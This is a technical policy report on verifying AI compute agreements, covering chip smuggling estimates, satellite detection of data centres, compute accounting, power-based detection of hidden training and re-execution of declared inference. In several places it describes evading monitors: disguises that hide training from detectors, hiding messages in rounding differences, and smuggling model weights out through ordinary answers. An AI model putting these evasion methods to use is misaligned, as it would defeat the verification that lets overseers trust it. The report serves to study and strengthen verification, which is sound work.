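The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so its officials have a strong reason to know where the chips go. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) nevertheless estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

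The researchers estimated the size of the trade in two ways. On the export side, they added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each one sells. The two methods gave median estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively.

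Most of the uncertainty on the export side comes from not knowing how much smuggling escapes detection. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists find between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling, a range informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The two methods roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but the Chinese side relies on a few press investigations.

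Other estimates overlap with this one. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Part of its evidence was 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which CNAS (2025) calls patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model.

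Official trade statistics have gaps as well. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and at the low end of its range Epoch AI assumes that none of them reached China. The discrepancy came to light because the import total could be compared with a count at the sites, a comparison that a registry would make routine.

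None of these records would give the early warning that Wasil and colleagues want, because the estimates came out months or years after the shipments. The estimates are also too imprecise. The high and low ends of Epoch AI's interval differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 40 clusters of 30,000 H100s, each of which could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a little over three months.

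Governments may have better figures that they keep secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the United States does, but still calls for a scheme requiring sellers to identify their customers. The US think tank IFP recommends that the government keep track of sales of American chips, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing without other states' cooperation.

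### How small a site can be found

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The figure comes from one study, in which Joshua Clymer tested an image classifier in 2025. The classifier found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it (0.5 to 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this does not establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already have better methods.

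Cooling equipment is a physical reason to expect a limit somewhere near this size. Large data centres need cooling towers or chiller plants that look out of place on a modest building, while a data centre a tenth of the size has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or hotel. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but they photograph the same exteriors and need access to the other state's airspace.

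Thermal images can help to establish when a site starts running. SatVu sells thermal satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, and its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises them as proof that a data centre has gone into operation. This is the vendor's own claim, addressed to investors. Thermal images also reveal little about the kind of computing a site does. DataCentreNews UK reported that SatVu has used them on a cryptocurrency mine in Texas.

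Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, which distinguishes them from most commercial buildings but not from cryptocurrency mines, cold stores or some factories. One estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could conceivably check that many. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, among millions of mid-size commercial customers. If a screening test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 2 million such customers, it would produce 20,000 false leads. The verifier would also need utilities in the state it is checking to cooperate, whereas it can collect satellite images without anyone's permission.

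Satellite monitoring of known large data centres rates as "deployed" on the maturity scale, because researchers and commercial analysts use it routinely. Automatic searches for unknown ones rate as "demonstrated". The work that Koopmanschap and Barten review includes no published adversarial tests of either method.

### Whether hidden chips are the weakest point

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capabilities with less computation, so a treaty would have to lower its compute threshold over time to cover the same systems. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden capacity would become infeasible before other parts of verification. Smaller data centres are harder to find because their signals are weaker and more ordinary buildings look like them. A registry tracks each chip individually, so in principle it works as well for 100 chips as for 100,000.

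A rough calculation shows how much depends on the threshold. It assumes that H100s achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed and that the run lasts about nine and a half months.

| Training limit (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it | Prospects for finding the site, from Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 100,000 | Good; even deliberate concealment would be difficult |
| 10^26 | 10,000 | Mostly good, but near the limit of the satellite test |
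| 10^25 | 1,000 | Much worse; the cooling looks ordinary |
| 10^24 | 100 | Poor; nothing distinctive on the outside |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a strict limit on training. Those limits cover the full range of their table. The prospects of finding a data centre also assume that nobody is trying to hide it. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents going undetected.

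MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more optimistic. Under the treaty it describes, the parties would locate and start tracking a very large share of existing chips on the first day, which would leave few to hide. A secret network of small sites would need technicians to set up and maintain tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report it. Inspectors could also demand to visit suspicious places. This is a good argument that a huge network of tiny sites would be hard to hide, but it is weaker for a single site with a small, loyal staff. It also depends on an accurate initial count, which nobody can yet make from public records.

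Koopmanschap and Barten accept part of this reasoning. If the registry captured every new chip, they write, the verifier would need to search for hidden capacity only when a state joined the agreement, because after that the declared stock could grow but the hidden stock could not. However, they assume that the tracking works. At present it does not, so the hidden stock can keep growing. Far more chips have reached China despite export controls than the 10,000 that might escape a satellite search.

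How much a hidden stock of chips matters depends on the agreement. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips Chinese companies would need to get significantly closer to the largest American companies. If two states mainly want to keep their relative positions, they might tolerate some uncertainty about a few hundred thousand chips. But if they ban every training run above 10^26 FLOP, one undetected site with 10,000 H100s could break the rule within a year. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay about a proposed slowdown of AI development, rates the collapse of a deal as a bigger risk than a covert project.

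Even with better satellites, governments would have to decide how many hidden chips they can accept. War on the Rocks compares this to the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when Washington and Moscow could not agree on a number of inspections. Each side's number reflected how much doubt its government would tolerate rather than a seismologist's estimate. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive verification.

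## Compute accounting

Compute accounting tries to establish what a data centre's chips have been doing, which a count of the chips does not show. The verifier estimates how much computation the site could have done, subtracts the work its operator has declared, and checks whether the difference is large enough for a forbidden training run. The method covers only chips that the verifier knows about.

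### The calculation

The verifier starts with the number of chips, which inspections or a registry can supply, and multiplies it by their peak speed and the length of the period. Chips rarely come close to their peak speed, so the verifier also multiplies by utilisation, the fraction of the peak that they achieve. The operator declares its jobs and the FLOP each one took, and the verifier confirms the declaration, for example by re-running samples of the work. Subtracting the declared total leaves the unexplained remainder:

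remainder = (chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds) − declared FLOP

Suppose an agreement forbids undeclared training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more. A site has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and its operator declares 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP of work over 90 days.

| Assumed utilisation | Possible computation (FLOP) | Remainder (FLOP) | Room for a forbidden run? |
|---|---|---|---|
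| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 0.3 × 10^25 | No |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

The site is invented, but the example follows the rule that Scher and Thiergart describe, in which an operator shows that too little computation is left over for a violation. Here the result depends entirely on the assumed utilisation. An honest operator could easily fail if the test assumes 50 per cent. If all its chips ran declared work for the full 90 days at 36 per cent utilisation, they would complete 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP and have no time for anything else. Its accounts would look the same as those of an operator that reached 50 per cent and used the difference for a secret run.

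The utilisation estimate has to be more precise at larger sites. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 13 percentage points of utilisation over the 90 days, but with 100,000 chips it uses only 1.3. Colossus 2, with 1.48 million H100-equivalents, could finish such a run in under five hours at 40 per cent utilisation. If the verifier's estimate for that site were uncertain by 10 points, the verifier could rule out only runs above roughly 10^27 FLOP over a 90-day period.

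### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

Developers measure utilisation in two ways. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the distinct operations that a job requires. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts all the operations the chips perform, including repeated calculations. Repetition is common in training, because chips can save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. Inference normally doesn't repeat calculations in this way, so the two measures are the same.

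Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration is accurate as a count of model FLOP. But a verifier who measured the hardware's activity would find an unexplained 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and could not tell from the totals whether the chips had repeated calculations or trained a second model.

Both measures are hard to estimate from outside. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. An MFU of around 50 per cent is common in training. The verifier could narrow the range by comparing the job with similar jobs on similar clusters, or by modelling it in detail, but significant uncertainty may remain.

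A chip's peak speed is also uncertain. Its maker might collude with the operator to misstate the speed, particularly if both are in the same country, so the verifier may need to compare the chip with a known one or examine its circuits. Peak speed also depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* gives the rated speed of an NVIDIA A100 as 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. A rule that counts only floating-point operations would miss the integer operations. The revoked US executive order on AI counted both.

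The verifier does not need to estimate utilisation for chips that physically cannot take part in a large training run. Such chips may be switched off, or they may sit in small groups of perhaps 128 whose outside connections can carry a chatbot's text but are too slow for the data that chips exchange in training. Scher and Thiergart consider these bandwidth limits promising because inspectors could check the network equipment without seeing any code. However, the limits might also block permitted work with images or video, and new training methods that need less communication could make them ineffective.

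### Measuring from outside the chip

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to account for compute using sensors the operator does not control. One counts chip-hours, one estimates operations from energy use, and one checks whether each chip's power draw or other physical activity matches its declared work. All three depend on tamper-resistant sensors and separate confirmation of the declared work.

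Counting chip-hours requires the least equipment. Electricity meters on the servers could show when the chips are active, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to reveal interference. The verifier then calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × MFU)

The site in the example has 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. At 50 per cent MFU, the declared work accounts for 15.6 million of them and leaves 6 million unexplained. The verifier assumes a high MFU so that an operator cannot gain hidden capacity by running its declared work more efficiently than expected. As a result, an honest but inefficient operator has hours it cannot explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps in return for payment, but they acknowledge that this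 would transfer technology between the parties.

The verifier estimates operations by multiplying the energy the chips consumed by the number of operations they perform per joule. The result is a count of hardware FLOP, so the agreement also has to limit how many hardware FLOP an operator may use for each model FLOP. The strictest limit would ban repeated calculations, which would make training substantially less efficient. A few ordinary meters can measure the energy use of a whole data centre, but their readings include cooling and other equipment. Measuring individual chips precisely may require redesigning the server.

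A larger difficulty is how much the energy used per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports measurements on an A100 ranging from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format. Even when the verifier knew that the declared work used a 16-bit format, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, largely because energy use also depends on the numbers being multiplied. A verifier who does not know the actual energy use has to allow for the highest value, and hidden work could use the difference.

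The researchers calculated the most hidden work that a meter could fail to exclude, as a fraction of everything the chip could do in its declared format. Both spare energy and spare time limit this amount. The worst case comes when declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity:

- Hidden operations cost as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the spare energy would pay for 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or 0.90 of capacity. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds another 0.26.
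- The remaining 58 per cent of the time is worth 2 × 0.58, or 1.16 of capacity, because 8-bit operations can run twice as fast.

Both limits come to 1.16, so the meter could miss more work than the chip could do in the whole period in its declared format. This ceiling is pessimistic because it combines several extremes that may not be possible together. But the researchers also paired jobs with and without hidden work that used the same total energy, and in one pair the hidden work equalled 0.41 of capacity.

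The ceiling falls to 0.34 if the verifier re-runs the declared work to measure its actual energy use and also knows the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power lower it to 0.059. Across the 10,000 chips in the example, this would be about 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP, too little for a forbidden run. That extrapolation is speculative because the researchers have not worked out how to extend their result from one chip to a whole facility. They also took their readings from the chip's own energy counter, whereas a verifier would use an external meter.

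### Telling training from inference

A verifier can avoid some of these problems by identifying whether chips are doing training or inference, which doesn't require converting energy into operations. Unlike inference, training includes a step that updates the model's weights after the chips have processed a batch of data and calculated how to improve the model. This update depends mainly on memory speed, so power draw dips briefly while it happens, giving training a distinctive pattern.

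A verifier can train software to recognise the difference from labelled examples. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, did this with nine readings that NVIDIA chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use. Their method works against a dishonest operator only if hardware-enabled mechanisms protect those readings from forgery. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did not need this protection because they took their readings from a current probe clamped around a chip's power cables.

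Alternatively, the verifier can record the permitted work and treat anything else as suspicious, so building the detector requires no examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) moved the measurement from the chip to the facility's power supply. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their combined power draw rises and falls in step. The paper used simulated data to test software that follows this rhythm even as it drifts.

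| Study | Equipment and data | Main result | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine GPU models; 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detection of the hardest disguises when new to the software |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one H200; 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of five seconds | 97% accuracy on AI models new to the software | At least 99% detection for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
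| Kimpson | Probe on one H200; 23.4 hours, one small AI model | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | Same result for five disguises, none adapted to the detector |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter; five-minute recordings | At least 96% detection with 1% false alarms | Strongest disguise hid up to 73% of recordings, but at least 87% of such runs were caught within a day |

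These are good results for such simple measurements, but a data centre would produce far more readings than the experiments did. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of recordings without training. Across 10,000 chips doing only permitted work, that would be about 300 false flags every half-minute. Kimpson reduced false alarms by requiring several suspicious readings close together, and got one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, though the chip was idle for most of that time. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the same frequency held, 10,000 monitored chips would raise over 1,100 alarms an hour.

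Hiding training took considerably more time or computation in the tests that measured the overhead. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The disguises that worked best against the facility meter varied the amount of work in each training step. In small experiments, Kimpson and colleagues found that an operator using them needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to train a model equally well. Scher and Thiergart had worried in 2024 that slowing training by 20 per cent might be enough to make it look like inference, a delay that a state could tolerate. The newer figures are more encouraging for verifiers, although someone may yet find a disguise with less overhead.

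An operator who knows how the detector works is more likely to evade it. In the last of five rounds of testing, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises using the internal details of their own detector, and the best of these evaded it up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining, the detector caught all the disguises it had been retrained on but still missed many new ones. The researchers compare this level of access to a developer stealing the regulator's detector, and call it a disaster scenario. Between rival states, such access might be normal, because Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the monitoring equipment so that the operator can be sure it contains no spying functions.

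The recordings of permitted work are another weak point. When Kimpson left a permitted activity out of them, the detector usually raised alarms whenever that activity took place, so the verifier would notice the mistake. But if the recordings contained some training, the detector could miss hidden training, and no alarms on permitted work would reveal the problem. A verifier would therefore have to witness the recording and regularly test the detector with known training. With recordings from only one day, the detector also raised alarms on 29 per cent of the same work on other days. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be an innocent mistake.

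A facility meter would be much easier to install than thousands of probes, and two readings a second were enough in the simulation. But Kimpson and colleagues have not tested their method on a real multi-chip site, and they had to build their own model of how inference uses power. Some inference jobs and scientific programs also use power in a regular rhythm and could cause false alarms. Energy storage between the chips and the meter might smooth out the rhythm. The method also cannot measure the size of a training run, so if an agreement permits small runs, the verifier still needs the accounts.

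### Cloud bills and regulatory reports

Cloud companies already keep part of these accounts. Chip-hours are the industry's standard billing unit, according to Baker and colleagues, and earlier researchers used "compute accounting" to mean estimating how much computation one cloud customer had used. A bill shows how long a customer rented the chips, but not how many operations the chips performed or why. Commercial bills are fairly trustworthy because customers would object to being overcharged and providers to being underpaid. But a state that controls both the customer and the provider could have them agree on a false record.

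Cloud records can also miss a training run that a customer splits among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold. Rahman and Tajdari explain that proposals for detecting this require each provider to recognise training on its own chips. Someone would then have to combine the providers' records.

Regulators have also asked developers for compute totals. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission if training its model takes more than 10^25 FLOP, so it has to estimate its training compute. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their cybersecurity and risk management practices.

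Such a report covers one model, whereas compute accounting covers everything a set of chips did. A verifier could still use these reports as a source for some of the declared work it subtracts in the accounts.

On the maturity scale, counting chip-hours is rated "deployed" for billing, and recognising training from a single chip's current is rated "demonstrated". Compute accounting between states is only "proposed", because none of these studies accounted for all the compute used in a working data centre. The adversarial tests so far have been limited to disguises that the researchers devised to test their own detectors. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of compute accounting "Medium" and, on their optimistic assumptions, thought it needed less than a year of work.

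### Why limits on training FLOP are weakening

Accurate compute accounts would show whether an operator had kept to a limit on training FLOP, but changes in how developers build and use AI are making such a limit less informative.

Distributed training makes it risky to exempt small data centres from the accounts. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together. Their remainders would have to be added up. If four sites each had the example's remainder of 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the combined remainder would be large enough for a forbidden run, even though no single site's would be. A long run at one site raises the same problem, because small remainders from successive quarters also add up.

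Reinforcement learning makes it unclear which operations count as training. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Making the attempts is inference, while updating the weights is training. If a developer uses 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP on attempts and 0.3 × 10^25 on updates, the run is far below a limit of 10^25 FLOP when only the updates count, and above it when both do.

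Sensors might also struggle with this kind of training, because long periods of it could look like ordinary inference. None of the three studies on real chips lists reinforcement learning among its main training workloads. Kimpson and colleagues limit their conclusions to training whose steps are synchronised and repeat at a rate within the range they searched.

A limit on training leaves a different gap because it does not count heavy use of inference. A site's AI systems could become much more capable even if every chip were doing declared inference and the accounts balanced exactly. Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, and finds no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the danger to come from inference and from further training of existing models.

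More efficient training methods add pressure to lower the limit, and a lower limit requires more precise accounting. If the limit in the example fell to 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would need to know the site's utilisation to within about 1.3 percentage points. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the time of day alone changed training speed by 1 to 2 per cent, or up to 0.8 percentage points at 40 per cent utilisation. Baker and colleagues therefore expect measurements from outside the chip to be most useful early in an agreement, while a small amount of undeclared computation is still tolerable.

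## Re-running samples of declared work

Compute accounting works only if the operator's declarations are true. An operator might declare a month of chatbot traffic but spend part of that month training a model. To test the declaration, the verifier can re-run a sample of the declared work on a machine it trusts and compare the results. This method, called re-execution, does not require the verifier to trust the operator's chips.

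Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, proposes these steps:

1. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, record what enters and leaves the prover's servers. The verifier receives only hashes of this traffic, while the prover keeps the data.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The prover feeds the matching data, with the settings needed to repeat the work, into a sealed group of machines. They recompute the hashes to confirm that nobody has changed the data.
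4. A processor repeats the calculation. It never receives the declared output, so it cannot simply copy it.
5. A simpler device compares the new output with the declared one, and only a verdict leaves the sealed area.

The prover has to commit to the whole record before it learns which parts the verifier will pick, so it cannot prepare honest data for those parts alone.

### How many samples are enough

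If a share p of the records is false and the verifier re-runs n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Records re-run | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so a verifier needs no more samples for a billion records than for a million. But the same share of records represents more computation at a larger site. If every record covers an equal amount of work, 1 per cent of what Colossus 2 could do in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation is about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for four runs that each break a limit of 10^25 FLOP. To rule out even one such run with 95 per cent confidence, the verifier would need about 1,400 samples rather than 300.

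The formula assumes that a re-run always exposes a false record. If it does so only half the time and 1 per cent of records are false, the chance that 300 samples expose at least one falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Re-runs can also wrongly reject honest records. If they do so 1 per cent of the time, 3,000 samples produce about 30 false alarms, but only about three correct detections when 0.1 per cent of records are false.

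The formula also assumes that the record covers everything the chips ran. A verifier cannot sample a training run that the prover left out, so re-execution needs separate evidence that the record is complete.

### Early work on training

Researchers first developed re-execution for commercial disputes. Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted a developer to be able to prove that it had trained a model itself, or a customer to check training it had paid for. The developer keeps a log of the model's weights at successive points, the data used between them, and settings such as the model's design. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the training on the logged data and measures how far the result is from the next saved set. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition that every step in a valid log must meet:

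d(θ_{i+1}, g(θ_i, x_i)) ≤ ε

Here θ_i is one saved set of weights, x_i the data, g the training procedure, d a measure of distance and ε the tolerance. The verifier can check a few steps without repeating the whole run. Proof-of-learning was designed partly so that checking would take less computation than training.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea for governments. Firmware on the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory. The operator would keep a training transcript detailed enough to prove to inspectors how its run had produced those weights. An invented transcript would then have to lead to the weights that were actually on the chip. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could collect many untracked chips. The design relies on trustworthy firmware in the operator's own chips.

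By 2023 other researchers had published attacks on proof-of-learning. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) responded with proof-of-training-data, which is any protocol that shows which data produced a model. In their version, the developer commits to a random seed before training, so it can't choose convenient random numbers afterwards. The verifier also uses the fact that models temporarily overfit, doing unusually well on examples they have just seen, to help determine whether a particular example was in the training data. The tests caught all the known attacks on proof-of-learning, but new attacks could still succeed. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an open problem.

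*SciCheck* (2026) explains why a verifier should compare short stretches of training rather than finished models. Two valid runs that start from different random weights end with different weights, but a few steps re-run from a committed starting point on committed data give the same result apart from rounding. The verifier therefore spot-checks several segments, allowing for small differences. A second AI model checks the training record for signs that a genuine run would not show, and the verifier rejects the run if too many steps look abnormal.

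Re-running inference is simpler than re-running training, because the weights stay fixed and each answer can be checked separately. A LessWrong reply to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the online version of Cankaya's draft, recommends starting with inference and auditing finished models until training verification is ready. Most of the measurements from 2025 and 2026 are also about inference.

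### Why identical work gives different numbers

Chips store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format, where the largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the chip first adds 1 to −65,504, the result rounds back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

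Different chips can return different results for the same calculation because they add numbers in different orders. Badash and colleagues gave two NVIDIA chips the same short multiplication, and the L40S returned 0 while the A100 returned 0.0020. Results can also change with the software version, the way a job is divided among chips, and the batch size. Batch size is the number of requests a chip processes together, and it changes constantly on a busy server.

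*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that, in software that turns text into lists of numbers, changing the batch size alone altered the results by only about 10^-7 in a 32-bit format and 10^-4 in a 16-bit one. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results.

In a chatbot, however, a tiny difference can change which word comes next, and every later word depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times with random word choice switched off and got 80 different answers. A verifier that demanded identical text would have accused an honest operator. If the verifier instead accepts any small difference, a dishonest operator might hide messages in the differences or use modified software that does extra work.

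### Allowing for small differences

Karvonen and colleagues tested a method, Token-DiFR, for setting that allowance. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To pick each token, it gives every candidate a score, adds random noise to the scores and takes the highest. If the prover and verifier generate the noise from the same seed, they should nearly always pick the same token, and in the experiments over 98 per cent of tokens matched. When the choices differ, Token-DiFR measures how far the declared token scored below the verifier's token on the verifier's machine. Rounding should change the choice only when two candidates are almost tied, so a large gap suggests that something else has changed.

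The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and rejects the work if the average exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it first runs the permitted model on trusted hardware, in all the configurations the parties accept, and measures how much honest results vary. Checking the text also takes less computing time than generating it, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process its tokens in parallel, often at three to five times the throughput.

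The researchers tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens for each configuration. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, they could detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly within 300 tokens. They needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect when only the model's cache, which stores intermediate results, was compressed. The method also worked when a provider adjusted its settings to fool a simpler statistical test, but this was a simple manipulation that the researchers devised themselves.

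Hardware differences made the smallest changes harder to detect. When the accepted configurations for the largest model included both A100 and H200 chips, the average could not reliably reveal a slight increase in randomness or a rare error in picking tokens. Matching the verifier's hardware and software to the prover's solved this. One legitimate software package differed so much from the rest that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. They think users should decide which differences to accept. Under a treaty, the parties would have to negotiate this, and a prover could ask for a wide tolerance by arguing that its equipment varies.

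A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal calculations. It detected 4-bit compression of the model from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than existing methods of this kind. But the prover has to save this extra data while the model runs. The comparison shows only that the model processed the text, so an operator could have produced the text some other way and passed it through the model afterwards.

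*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses re-execution to detect an attacker who hides a model's weights in its ordinary answers. The paper estimates how much honest answers can vary, which limits how much an attacker can hide. The tests used open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest commercial systems.

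Setting a tolerance is harder for AI agents, which work in many stages and use outside tools. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) requires the parties to fix a measure of distance and a threshold for each stage when they commit to the record. The record also has to include what the tools returned, because a web search might give different results a month later. According to the paper, the choice of threshold limits this kind of verification more than the number of samples does. If the threshold is too loose, a false record can pass every re-run.

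### Reproducing every bit

The verifier would not need a tolerance if it could reproduce the prover's rounding exactly. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that this is usually possible. Ordinary inference software gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip type, software versions, number format, division of work among chips and batch size were the same, including on two A100s in different companies' data centres. The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and operators would have to avoid these.

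Of these conditions, only batch size changes while a model is running, and it can be recorded as one whole number per pass through the model. Earlier researchers instead rewrote the software so that batch size did not affect the results, which reduced throughput by about 20 per cent. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own version of such software.

The verifier does not need the same chips to re-run the work. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, and it predicted every bit of a full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. Badash and colleagues independently reproduced large matrix multiplications, the main operation in both training and inference, with complete success on three generations of NVIDIA chips. To use their method, the verifier needs to know only which type of chip did the work.

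These results let a verifier replace a statistical judgement with a pass-or-fail test, and they rate as "demonstrated" on the maturity scale. They also remove most of the excuses for a mismatch. But Cankaya has not optimised the program for speed, which limits how many samples a verifier could re-run. Both teams studied only NVIDIA chips, so researchers would probably have to work out how Huawei's chips round numbers before a verifier could check much of China's work this way.

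Developers can also repeat training exactly, within limits. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a system that exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model. Developers can generally get identical results on the same platform and software release, but they cannot count on them across chip types or software versions.

### Recording the traffic

Even when a re-run matches perfectly, the chip may also have done other work. Kimpson included recordings in which training alternated with permitted inference on the same chip. A verifier who re-ran only the inference would reproduce it correctly and miss the training. Power sensors might detect the extra work, and network taps could make its results hard to use.

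A tap at the edge of a data centre captures all traffic between its chips and the outside world, including users' questions, the answers and the operator's instructions. If the record accounts for all this traffic, a hidden job has no easy way to send out its results. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at the edge would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price. Taps on the connections inside would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent and could probably record only random samples, because the chips exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world.

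Similar equipment is already in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp network traffic in Frankfurt. But unlike an exchange, which wants its own taps to work, a prover may want to get around them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device for that situation that would not require both sides to trust the same processor. The device would hash all the traffic, overwrite any part of a packet other than its contents where an operator could hide a message, and remove signals hidden in the packets' timing. A simple optical splitter would give the prover a copy of every hash on its way to the verifier, so the prover could recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else was leaking.

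The designers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but so far it has only been proposed. It would work only if guards and sensors ensured that no other connection left the building. The prover would also have to store everything the device had hashed for as long as the agreement required. The operator could still hide instructions in the free text of incoming questions, which the device would not rewrite.

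Taps are easier to use for inference than for training. Cankaya's system draft suggests monitoring groups of a few hundred inference chips, which can work without exchanging much data with other groups. A training run might occupy a whole cluster, so either the monitored group would have to be that large or the taps would have to handle the heavy traffic between chips.

### Checking that memory is empty

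A hidden model also has to be stored somewhere between jobs. If the prover erases its machines' memory and can prove it, any hidden model stored there is deleted, and reloading it through the taps would leave a trace.

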